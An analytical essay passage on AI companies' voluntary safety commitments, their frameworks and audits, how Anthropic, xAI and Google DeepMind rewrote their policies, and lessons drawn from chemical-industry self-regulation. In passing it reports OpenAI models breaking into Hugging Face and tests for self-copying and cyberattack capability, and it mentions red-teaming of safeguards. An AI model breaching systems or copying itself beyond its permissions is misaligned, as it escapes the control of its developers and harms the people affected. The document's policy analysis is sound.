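The timing makes this a reasonable worry. Basu describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Public pressure for a law was strong after those incidents, and opponents of legislation could now point to the accord's six signatures. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. He thought the race drives the companies to make unsafe decisions and leaves the public to bear the harm. The companies' promises to audit themselves do not end that race.

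But legislation was already stuck when the companies signed. Members of Congress had introduced bills on advanced AI, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress saw as early attempts at a framework. Duball reports that Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in the technology had made a House task force's earlier proposals obsolete and that agreement was "elusive". Trump opposed federal legislation on AI safety. On the day of the accord, he asked Congress for one AI law, which would adopt the term "super intelligence".

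Congress would therefore have been unlikely to pass a mandatory review law in autumn 2026 if the six companies had refused to sign. The effect on the next Congress is harder to predict. Companies could cite smooth audits as proof that a law is unnecessary, but supporters of a law will have a new argument if the audits turn out to be superficial.

Supporters of the accord can also say that it leads towards legislation. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reported this as leaving later legislation possible. Companies that have hired auditors and set up board committees might be less opposed to a law requiring them, since they would already be paying for both. Legislators could also see what the audits had missed.

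The supporters' other main argument is that a voluntary framework is faster than a law. If the companies keep to the December dates, all six will have hired auditors three months after signing. A bill would have needed majorities in a divided Congress and the signature of a president who did not want it. This argument is convincing if the audits are good enough to find serious problems. None of the deadlines had arrived by early December, so there was no evidence yet.

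### Why Anthropic could sign

Anthropic signed the accord four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit. This did not contradict its earlier refusal, because the accord's four layers deal with how a company monitors its own models, and Anthropic could accept them without giving up either of its red lines.

The accord also required little change from Anthropic, which had already committed to using outside evaluators. The White House gained more, because an agreement on AI safety would have looked much weaker without the signature of the company whose chief executive had warned most loudly about the risks.

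It is less clear how free Anthropic was to refuse. By September the government had cut it off from Pentagon work and forced two of its models off the market. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, which gave it another reason to avoid a new dispute. But Microsoft and Amazon went to the same lunch and did not sign, and there is no public evidence that the White House threatened anyone who hesitated. Refusing was probably safer for them, though, because they had not spent the year fighting the administration in court.

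Signing did give Anthropic regular contact with officials it had been in dispute with. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator in the dispute over Claude, is one of the task force's vice chairs. He attended the December 3 meeting where Anthropic and the other signatories agreed on their deadlines.

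## Do AI companies keep their voluntary commitments?

It is too early to tell whether the signatories of the White House accord will keep their promises. But AI companies have made similar promises to governments before, and researchers have checked whether the companies kept some of them.

The most detailed check covers eight commitments that AI companies made to the Biden White House. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made them in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find flaws (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their models from theft and reward outsiders who report weaknesses. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and can't do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as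 climate change.

Wang and colleagues divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They looked for evidence in material the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately judged all 16 companies on all 30 indicators. They agreed on 76% of the 480 judgements and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

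The average company passed 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off.

### How a promise became a score

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The commitment included secure storage, a programme to detect threats from insiders, and access only for staff who need it. Wang and colleagues turned each into an indicator.

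| Indicator | Companies that passed |
|---|---|
| **Security practices for model weights** | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| **Programme to detect insider threats** | Anthropic |
| **Access limited to relevant staff** | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

The 16 companies were each assessed on three indicators. They passed 8 of the 48 assessments, an average of 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The paper's tables show Palantir passing all three indicators, which would raise the average to 23%, but its text lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero.

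A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might have a good programme against insider threats and keep it secret to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect.

The scoring was generous in other places. Companies that make no audio or images got full marks for labelling them, which helped raise that commitment's average to 92%. Meta passed the indicator on protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The 53% average could therefore overstate or understate how many promises the companies kept.

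We also don't know whether the promises changed anything, because we don't know what the companies would have done without them. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which they would have wanted to do anyway to attract customers. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, though both groups had more than 15 months to produce evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments, in which case the scores partly reflect what kind of company signed early.

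### Who published a safety framework after Seoul?

Governments collected further promises at a series of international AI summits. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not done so by late April 2024.

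At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that was easier to check. According to the law firm Freshfields, each agreed to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would measure and manage the risks of its most advanced models. Each framework had to set thresholds above which the company would consider risks intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined later.

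*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published frameworks by late 2025. Six signatories had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung also signed at Seoul but are in neither group, so the paper accounts for 18 of at least 20 signatories.

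The Seoul promise doesn't explain all 12 frameworks. Anthropic published the first version of its own in September 2023, before the promise. The promise more plausibly explains xAI's framework, which first appeared as a draft in February 2025, the month of the French summit.

A company that publishes nothing may still be doing safety work. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 Chinese companies signed a separate set of safety commitments in December 2024. One of them, DeepSeek, has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but did not release the results. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments and has no published framework, so a count of public documents would miss this work.

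### What do the frameworks commit companies to?

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI graded the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving firm commitments more credit than phrases such as "we may consider".

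The table shows the results alongside the scores for the 2023 commitments. The two scales measure different things, so only the companies' rankings can be compared.

| Company | 2023 commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 80% | 34% |
| **OpenAI** | 83% | 33% |
| **G42** | Did not sign | 24% |
| **Meta** | 67% | 21% |
| **Google** | 77% | 20% |
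| **Microsoft** | 73% | 18% |
| **Amazon** | 67% | 18% |
| **xAI** | Did not sign | 16% |
| **Nvidia** | 50% | 16% |
| **Magic** | Did not sign | 11% |
| **Naver** | Did not sign | 10% |
| **Cohere** | 43% | 8% |

The median framework scored 18%, partly because the criteria are demanding, as they come from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best practice on every criterion from the other 11 companies would score 54%, so most companies could do much better by using existing practices. The third-place score, for the United Arab Emirates technology company G42, deserves some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

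Vague wording makes it hard to judge whether a company has complied. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Many also kept discretion over the most important decisions, so a company that said it "may consider" pausing development could continue without breaking its promise.

Some frameworks also tie a company's standards to its competitors' behaviour. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. This is the replaceability argument applied to safety standards, and if every company relies on it, one company lowering its standards can lead the others to lower theirs.

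A company may get a high grade for the strong commitments in its framework and still ignore them. In July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's tests and limits, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The February draft of that framework had also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI could reply that the draft was not binding, but the final framework, published in August after Grok 4's release, no longer contained those thresholds.

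### Promises that companies rewrote

xAI's August version also weakened other commitments. The draft had promised that outside testers would try to break the model's safeguards, while the final version said only that xAI "may" give testers information. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately of certain threats became a statement that xAI "may" notify them.

Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. The old version gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration. The new one refers to "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates, without a number. It also replaces the names of three internal oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear public justification for either company's changes. They accept that internal practice may not have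 changed, but outsiders can't tell whether it has.

Anthropic made a larger change on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Earlier versions had relied on if-then commitments, which required stricter safeguards once a model reached a certain level of capability. Hegseth gave Anthropic his deadline the same day, but the reasons Anthropic gave, at length, concern its competitors and the wider political climate.

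Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high, and slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared.
- **Little government action.** Anthropic had hoped that dangerous capabilities would persuade governments to regulate every developer, but politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and growth.
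- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** Protecting model weights from the most capable states, for example, would probably need help from national security agencies.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI give another of Anthropic's reasons in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They explain that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

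Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but came to support it on balance. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought an honest statement of its limits was better than a promise it would not keep. An earlier version of the policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund still worried that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

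Some critics were harsher. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. The exception for competitors was in a footnote, and many people had thought the promise was firm. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *responsible scaling policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company.

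Anthropic did keep an important part of the old policy. In May 2025 it introduced the stricter safeguards that the policy required for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, even though it was not certain its models had crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 keeps those safeguards but weakens the promises that would have been the most expensive to keep, those about more capable future models. Such promises are of limited use to the public if a company can withdraw them before they take effect.

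### What replaced the promise to pause?

Anthropic's new policy relies more on disclosure. The company has to publish a report on its models' overall risks every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals. It calls these goals non-binding but publicly grades its progress towards them.

One of those goals, set in February, was to build an internal method by January 1, 2027 for finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal on October 6. Because the goal had a date and a measure of success, it is easier to check than most of the 2023 commitments. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and it had expected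 with "moderate confidence" to succeed.

Anthropic has kept revising the policy, reaching version 3.4 by July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0. It publishes each new version with a marked-up comparison to the previous one, so outsiders can at least see what it has removed.

On November 30, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company wanted safety and security measures to keep up with development. This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic dropped the promise because it would never pause. However, the announcement covered only general release, while the old promise also covered training, and Anthropic can end the pause whenever it chooses.

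By August 2026, OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, after its models broke into Hugging Face and its Astra model neared a critical threshold for cyberattack capabilities. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. That substantial expense suggests that OpenAI was tightening at least some of its controls. But a company that rewrites its rules just as a model approaches a threshold should publish the old and new text together, so that outsiders can check whether the threshold moved.

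Other reviews in 2026 found companies retreating from their commitments. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, had seven experts grade nine companies that summer. Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) reports that the experts found companies reversing earlier bans on military use and abandoning red lines. Anthropic came first overall, but the reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements". AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) adds that the industry as a whole did poorly on preventing existential threats. In the same week, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that a third-party review found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

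### Do precise promises and outside checks help?

Wang and colleagues recommend that governments ask for precise commitments, fit them to each company's role and require evidence that the public can check. These recommendations are sensible, but the data don't show that companies keep precise promises more often than vague ones. Twelve of the 16 companies passed the vague indicator "advance AI safety research", which almost any safety research would satisfy. Only four passed a much more specific indicator on setting up bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses. Precision makes a broken promise easier to spot, which could put pressure on companies to keep it, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

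Requiring companies to publish evidence may help them keep their commitments. They averaged 64% on public reporting, the only 2023 commitment that required publication, compared with 53% overall. But researchers who look only at published documents will find more evidence for a promise to publish than for other promises.

Formal agreements with an outside body may help too. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to pass the 2023 indicator on sharing information with the government, because both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Nearly six months after the looser promise at Bletchley, only one developer in four had reportedly given access. These numbers are very small, though, and Wang and colleagues counted the signed agreements themselves as the evidence of sharing, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the agreements worked.

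Outside checks remain limited in the published frameworks. G42 promises annual external audits. In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues graded, Anthropic promised a review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

Differences between companies make it hard to isolate the effect of any of these features. The 2023 commitments were nearly identical for all 16 signatories, so their wording can't explain why OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. They include the largest and best-funded developers, which can afford more safety staff and publish more documents. A stronger study would follow the same companies over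 time and compare promises that have deadlines and outside checks with promises that have neither.

California's law SB 53 may provide some of that evidence. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to write promises that are hard to break.

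## Do voluntary agreements lead to stronger law or delay it?

California's SB 53 legally requires a practice that AI companies had begun voluntarily. But a voluntary agreement can also lead legislators to think they don't need a law. Economists have studied both possibilities since the 1990s, mostly in pollution control, where companies have made many such agreements and the emissions data are public.

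### What a threatened law is worth

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) presents the best-known model. A regulator and a company negotiate over a voluntary standard, and if they fail to agree, the legislature may pass a law. The company accepts the standard if meeting it costs no more than the expected cost of the law, which is the cost of complying with the law multiplied by the chance that it passes. If a law would cost the company $100 million and has a 30% chance of passing, the company will spend up to $30 million on voluntary measures. If the chance is 5%, it will spend at most $5 million.

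The regulator has a limit too, because it should refuse any agreement that prevents less harm than it could expect from holding out for the law. Suppose the law would prevent $200 million of harm, or $2 for every dollar the company spends. Voluntary measures might prevent $2.50 per dollar, since the company can choose the cheapest methods. At a 30% chance, holding out prevents $60 million of harm on average, and the company can match that by spending $24 million. (These harm figures are invented.)

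| Chance of a law | Least the regulator should accept | Most the company will spend |
|---|---|---|
| **30%** | $24 million | $30 million |
| **5%** | $4 million | $5 million |

Bargaining power decides where the standard falls between the two limits. A company will spend $24 million if it can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but up to $30 million if the regulator can make one. The size of the threat matters much more, because the best deal available with a 5% threat is far worse for the public than the worst acceptable deal with a 30% threat.

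In an earlier version of the model, from Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), a strong enough threat of legislation can produce the ideal amount of pollution control, but may not. In the example, once the chance of a law reaches 80%, a regulator with all the bargaining power can get as much protection as the law would provide, at a lower cost. At a 30% chance, the public does better with an agreement than by relying on the law to pass, but it gets at most $75 million of protection, compared with $200 million under the law.

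In the model, the chance of a law is fixed, but companies can lobby to reduce it. Cutting the chance from 30% to 5% would save this company up to $25 million on voluntary measures. A company that signs an agreement while lobbying against legislation may therefore be reducing the amount it has to spend under that agreement.

When several companies face the same threat of regulation, each would prefer the others to do the work of avoiding it. Suppose a threatened tax has an expected cost of $3 million for each of ten companies, and the industry can avoid it by spending $20 million in total. Seven companies could share the bill at about $2.9 million each. If one of them left, the other six would have to pay $3.3 million each, which is more than the tax's expected cost, so the agreement would collapse. All seven therefore have a reason to stay, while the other three pay nothing. *Voluntary Agreements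 with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) reaches a similar result, in which some companies join even though others take advantage of them. Similarly, if the White House accord makes a federal law less likely, Microsoft and Amazon benefit without having signed the accord.

### Doing just enough to prevent a campaign

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue that companies can prevent a campaign for a law by improving their behaviour. People who want a law have to spend money and time organising to get one, so companies need to improve only until the law would add too little to justify the effort.

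Suppose a law would be worth $50 million to people living near chemical plants, and they could be certain of winning it by spending $20 million on a campaign. If the companies voluntarily provided $30 million of the benefit, the law would add only $20 million, so the campaign would no longer be worthwhile. The residents would end up with $30 million, the same as if they had paid for the campaign and won the law. The companies would avoid the cost of the stricter law.

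If organising cost $45 million, the companies would have to provide only $5 million. Self-regulation therefore gives the least to people who find it hardest to organise, such as those who are scattered or don't know they are at risk, even if a law would help them just as much.

The residents in this example are no worse off, because they could still campaign if the companies did less. That reasoning fails if they can't see what the companies are doing. They might give up a campaign in return for measures that don't exist, or that the companies later withdraw, and then have to organise again. It also fails if the campaigners are not the people at risk, since companies could satisfy the campaigners and leave the people at risk unprotected.

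Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on releases of toxic chemicals, using growth in the membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. They found that a greater threat led companies to cut their releases. However, conservation groups can also damage a company through boycotts and bad publicity, so fear of regulation may not fully explain the cuts.

### What Responsible Care changed

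The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but did not say by how much. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies graded their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

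King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They took emissions of 246 chemicals from the reports that US factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), weighted them by toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business.

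Companies were more likely to join if they were dirtier, larger or better known (measured by whether business students recognised their names). After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. Non-members' yearly rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points compared with the late 1980s, while members' rose by less than 2. The programme may have directed public pressure at the companies outside it, King and Lenox suggest. When they compared each company with its own record over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude only that membership didn't help.

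This result is compatible with the idea that the threat of a law makes companies behave better. A law would have applied to both members and non-members, so both had a reason to reduce their emissions. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Comparing the two groups can show the effect of membership, but not the effect of a threat that both faced.

A more serious problem is that companies chose whether to join. If those with stubborn pollution problems joined to get help, members would look worse than non-members even if the programme worked. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this using information about each company's other plants. For example, political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, but it should not directly change pollution at a Dow plant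 in Louisiana.

Their study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by 4% a year, so the difference amounts to about four years of progress. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found a smaller increase, of 7 to 9% in air pollution relative to plant size, and only in some versions of the analysis. The size of the effect is uncertain, but neither paper found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

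Responsible Care did much better on accidents than on emissions. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still have saved $180 million a year. A likely reason accidents fell more is that an explosion harms the company's own workers and plant, while emissions mostly harm other people. Sharing advice can help companies that already want to prevent a problem, but it is less useful when a company would rather not pay for the improvement.

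### Audits and penalties

In 2005 the association made outside certification compulsory. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other companies before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, which covers 1,460 plants, found no significant effect on accidents either.

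The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals, but did not hold it to a particular level of emissions. This may be part of the reason for the disappointing results, but it can't be the only one. The association modelled its certification on ISO 14001, an international standard that also covers management systems. In a 2013 draft of their paper, Vidovic and colleagues described two of the most systematic studies of ISO 14001, both of which found that certified plants cut their emissions more than others. ISO 14001 may have attracted more committed companies because it is voluntary, whereas Responsible Care required all its members to be certified under its own programme.

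King later became more hopeful about Responsible Care. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, he reported new evidence that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste.

The best evidence for penalties comes from nuclear power. US operators jointly run a safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members. King and Lenox report that the institute has twice shared its assessment of a member with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one case. Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, and called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The industry was also small and its companies competed little, so the threat of a shutdown may not fully explain the institute's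 success.

The White House accord's audits, which go only to the company's own board, are more like Responsible Care's audits than the nuclear institute's inspections.

### A government scheme with a target

The EPA ran its own voluntary scheme, the 33/50 programme, in the early 1990s. It aimed to cut releases and transfers of toxic chemicals by 33% from 1988 levels by 1992, and by 50% by 1995, according to *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* in the magazine *Resources*. Responsible Care had no numerical targets. Innes and Sam (2008) quote the EPA's assurance that it would not give special scrutiny to companies that stayed out or relax enforcement for those that joined.

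Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that public recognition and the chance to avoid the costs of mandatory rules both gave companies strong incentives to take part. Segerson and Miceli's model would predict the second incentive. Khanna and Damon also found that participants cut their releases more than non-participants did.

Other economists disputed that the programme deserved the credit. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied companies the agency had invited in 1991, across 19 industries. They concluded that emissions fell between 1991 and 1995 because of a trend independent of the programme. *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) again found faster reductions among participants, though the effect was weaker when participation was recorded by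 company rather than at a more detailed level.

The choice of starting year makes the programme's results look better. The programme measured progress from 1988 but invited companies in 1991, so it could count reductions they had made before it existed. The White House accord raises a similar problem, since some of its commitments cover things the companies were already doing.

### Did laws on pollution come anyway?

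Economists have tested less thoroughly whether these programmes delayed legislation than whether they reduced pollution. Some evidence of delay comes from climate policy. Böhringer and Rutherford report that campaigns for voluntary agreements led several members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to suspend plans for carbon dioxide taxes. The chemical industry may have wanted a similar result. In their draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite Givel, who used the trade association's formerly confidential documents to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation.

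In 1988, laws and regulations covered 13% of the activities in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. By 2002 they covered 75%, according to a draft by Vidovic and colleagues. Legislators may have adopted practices that members had shown to be affordable, or acted because voluntary progress was too slow. The laws might also have come sooner without the programme. The figures don't show which of these happened, but they do show that joining a voluntary programme doesn't necessarily prevent regulation.

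Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, offers another explanation of why weak agreements and missing laws often go together. Governments may turn to voluntary agreements because political opposition has already made a tax impossible. In that case, companies would not make a tax more likely by refusing to take part.

### Which AI promises became law?

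Within two and a half years of Anthropic's first safety framework, both the European Union and California had rules that referred to such frameworks. Stelling and colleagues compare the two. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. In California, the framework must also cover models the developer uses only internally, but the fines are for violating the developer's own framework.

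California let each company decide much of what it promises, so the fines are only as strict as those promises. Once a company rewrites a promise, as xAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have done, the fines no longer enforce the original.

Voluntary frameworks can still make a stricter law easier to pass. Stelling and colleagues point out that when one company commits to a specific measure, others have a harder time arguing that it is impractical. The gap between companies was largest on governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and who checks them. A company that copied the best existing practice on each governance criterion would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Legislators could close much of that gap by requiring only what at least one developer has already promised.

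The frameworks are a poor basis for law in other respects. Stelling and colleagues conclude that they currently work better as internal planning tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. A law that adopts them without adding firm requirements will have the same weakness.

### When governments preferred promises

Britain obtained the Bletchley testing promises in 2023 but did not regulate the development of advanced AI. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) show that the government already preferred light regulation before then. The promises may therefore not be the reason there was no law. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered existing regulation sufficient and recommended a voluntary code for telling users when AI was making significant decisions. In 2022, when ministers were looking for economic benefits from leaving the EU, a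 government policy paper asked regulators to prefer guidance or voluntary measures to new burdens on AI companies.

The Bletchley promises can't have caused a policy that came before them, though they may have made that policy easier to maintain. The UK government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the most advanced AI but had not introduced them by mid-2025.

In the United States, Vice President Vance said that cooperating with companies was better than regulating them, but a federal safety law had already stalled when the companies signed the accord. Lyon's explanation fits both countries fairly well, because each government turned to voluntary measures when it did not want stronger ones or could not get them.

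The accord's terms also fit Segerson and Miceli's prediction about weak threats. The companies accepted duties without deadlines in September, when a federal law looked very unlikely, and added deadlines in December, after the Democrats had won Congress. This is only weak evidence that the election mattered, since the companies had already planned to meet again.

### Where the chemical comparison fails

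Segerson and Miceli assume in their model that an agreement removes the threat of legislation. The White House can't offer AI developers that, because Congress or a state could pass a law the day after they sign. Signing is therefore worth less to a developer than to the company in the model, and developers should be willing to do less in return. An accord with the White House is also less likely to rule out a stricter law.

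The AI industry also has far fewer leading companies than the chemical industry. King and Lenox studied about 1,500 chemical companies, of which only 130 belonged to Responsible Care when it began. Six companies signed the White House accord, and a group that small can watch its members more easily and has more to lose from one member's accident. In this respect AI is closer to nuclear power, but nuclear operators hardly competed with one another, while AI developers compete intensely and gain from releasing a model first.

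Researchers could test Responsible Care because US law made chemical plants report their emissions every year, whether or not they had joined. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI developers file no comparable yearly count of the harm or risk their models create, so a voluntary programme could fail for years before anyone could prove it.

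Chemical companies were also subject to pollution laws throughout, and Responsible Care was meant to go beyond them. Many AI promises address risks that few specific laws cover. Keeping such a promise could therefore add more protection than Responsible Care did, but if a developer breaks it, there may be no legal minimum to limit the damage.

Delay may also be more dangerous in AI. The chemical association took 16 years to make outside audits compulsory. Stelling and colleagues note that older industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, while some harms from AI could be irreversible or global. A late pollution law can still stop future emissions, but an AI law passed after an irreversible disaster could do little about it.

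## What has taking part in drafting AI rules changed?

The European Union and California published successive versions of their AI rules, and some developers published letters asking for changes, so readers can compare what the companies requested with what the next version contained.

### What a changed draft can prove

Comparing drafts of a rule with a company's dated letters can show that the company asked for a change before it was made. The company may have caused the change, but officials may already have planned it, or several other groups may have asked for the same thing. The evidence of the company's influence is stronger when its request was specific and unusual, or when officials say they acted on it.

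Drafts also don't show every kind of influence. They contain no record of phone calls, and drafters may leave a strict rule out of every version because they expect companies to object.

A change that developers wanted doesn't necessarily weaken a rule or harm the public. For example, a narrower duty that a regulator can enforce may protect people better than a broad one that nobody can interpret.

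### How experts wrote the European code

The AI Act left a lot for the drafters of the code of practice to decide. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that legislators introduced the concept of general-purpose AI late in the process, so the Act's provisions on it were relatively vague. It concludes that industry participation did a lot to shape the code.

The work began in July 2024. The European Commission says it involved more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and member states, and that the experts who led the drafting received over 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops.

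The Commission invited developers to special workshops with the experts chairing the process, in addition to the plenary sessions that everyone attended, so that developers could contribute at every stage. Even the first draft drew on one of these workshops. The extra access had a practical reason, since developers know how their models work and would have to carry out the measures, but it also gave them more chances to argue for easier measures.

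The experts published drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on July 10, 2025. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they wrote that they had "refined Commitments and Measures" after reviewing feedback on the second draft. Their statement confirms that feedback mattered, but it doesn't link any change to a particular company.

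Companies could take part in drafting the code without promising to sign it. This gave the large developers some leverage, because a voluntary code that none of them signed would have been of little use to the Commission. Google and Meta complained publicly in early 2025 that the drafts went beyond the Act.

### Which safety provisions changed

The clearest change was to the list of risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess. The first draft listed six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; manipulation; the automation of AI research; and large-scale discrimination. The third draft listed four, and discrimination had moved to a separate list of risks for "potential consideration". Civil society groups objected that this made protecting fundamental rights optional.

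The final code kept the four compulsory risks but partly answered the objection by also requiring developers to look for other systemic risks and to consider fundamental rights when they do. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) still lists threats to fundamental rights among the risks these developers must address. But the final text is weaker than the first draft on discrimination, because a developer can consider the risk and conclude that its model doesn't pose it. Shortening the list suited developers, but it also suited people who wanted the code to focus on catastrophes, so it is poor evidence of corporate influence.

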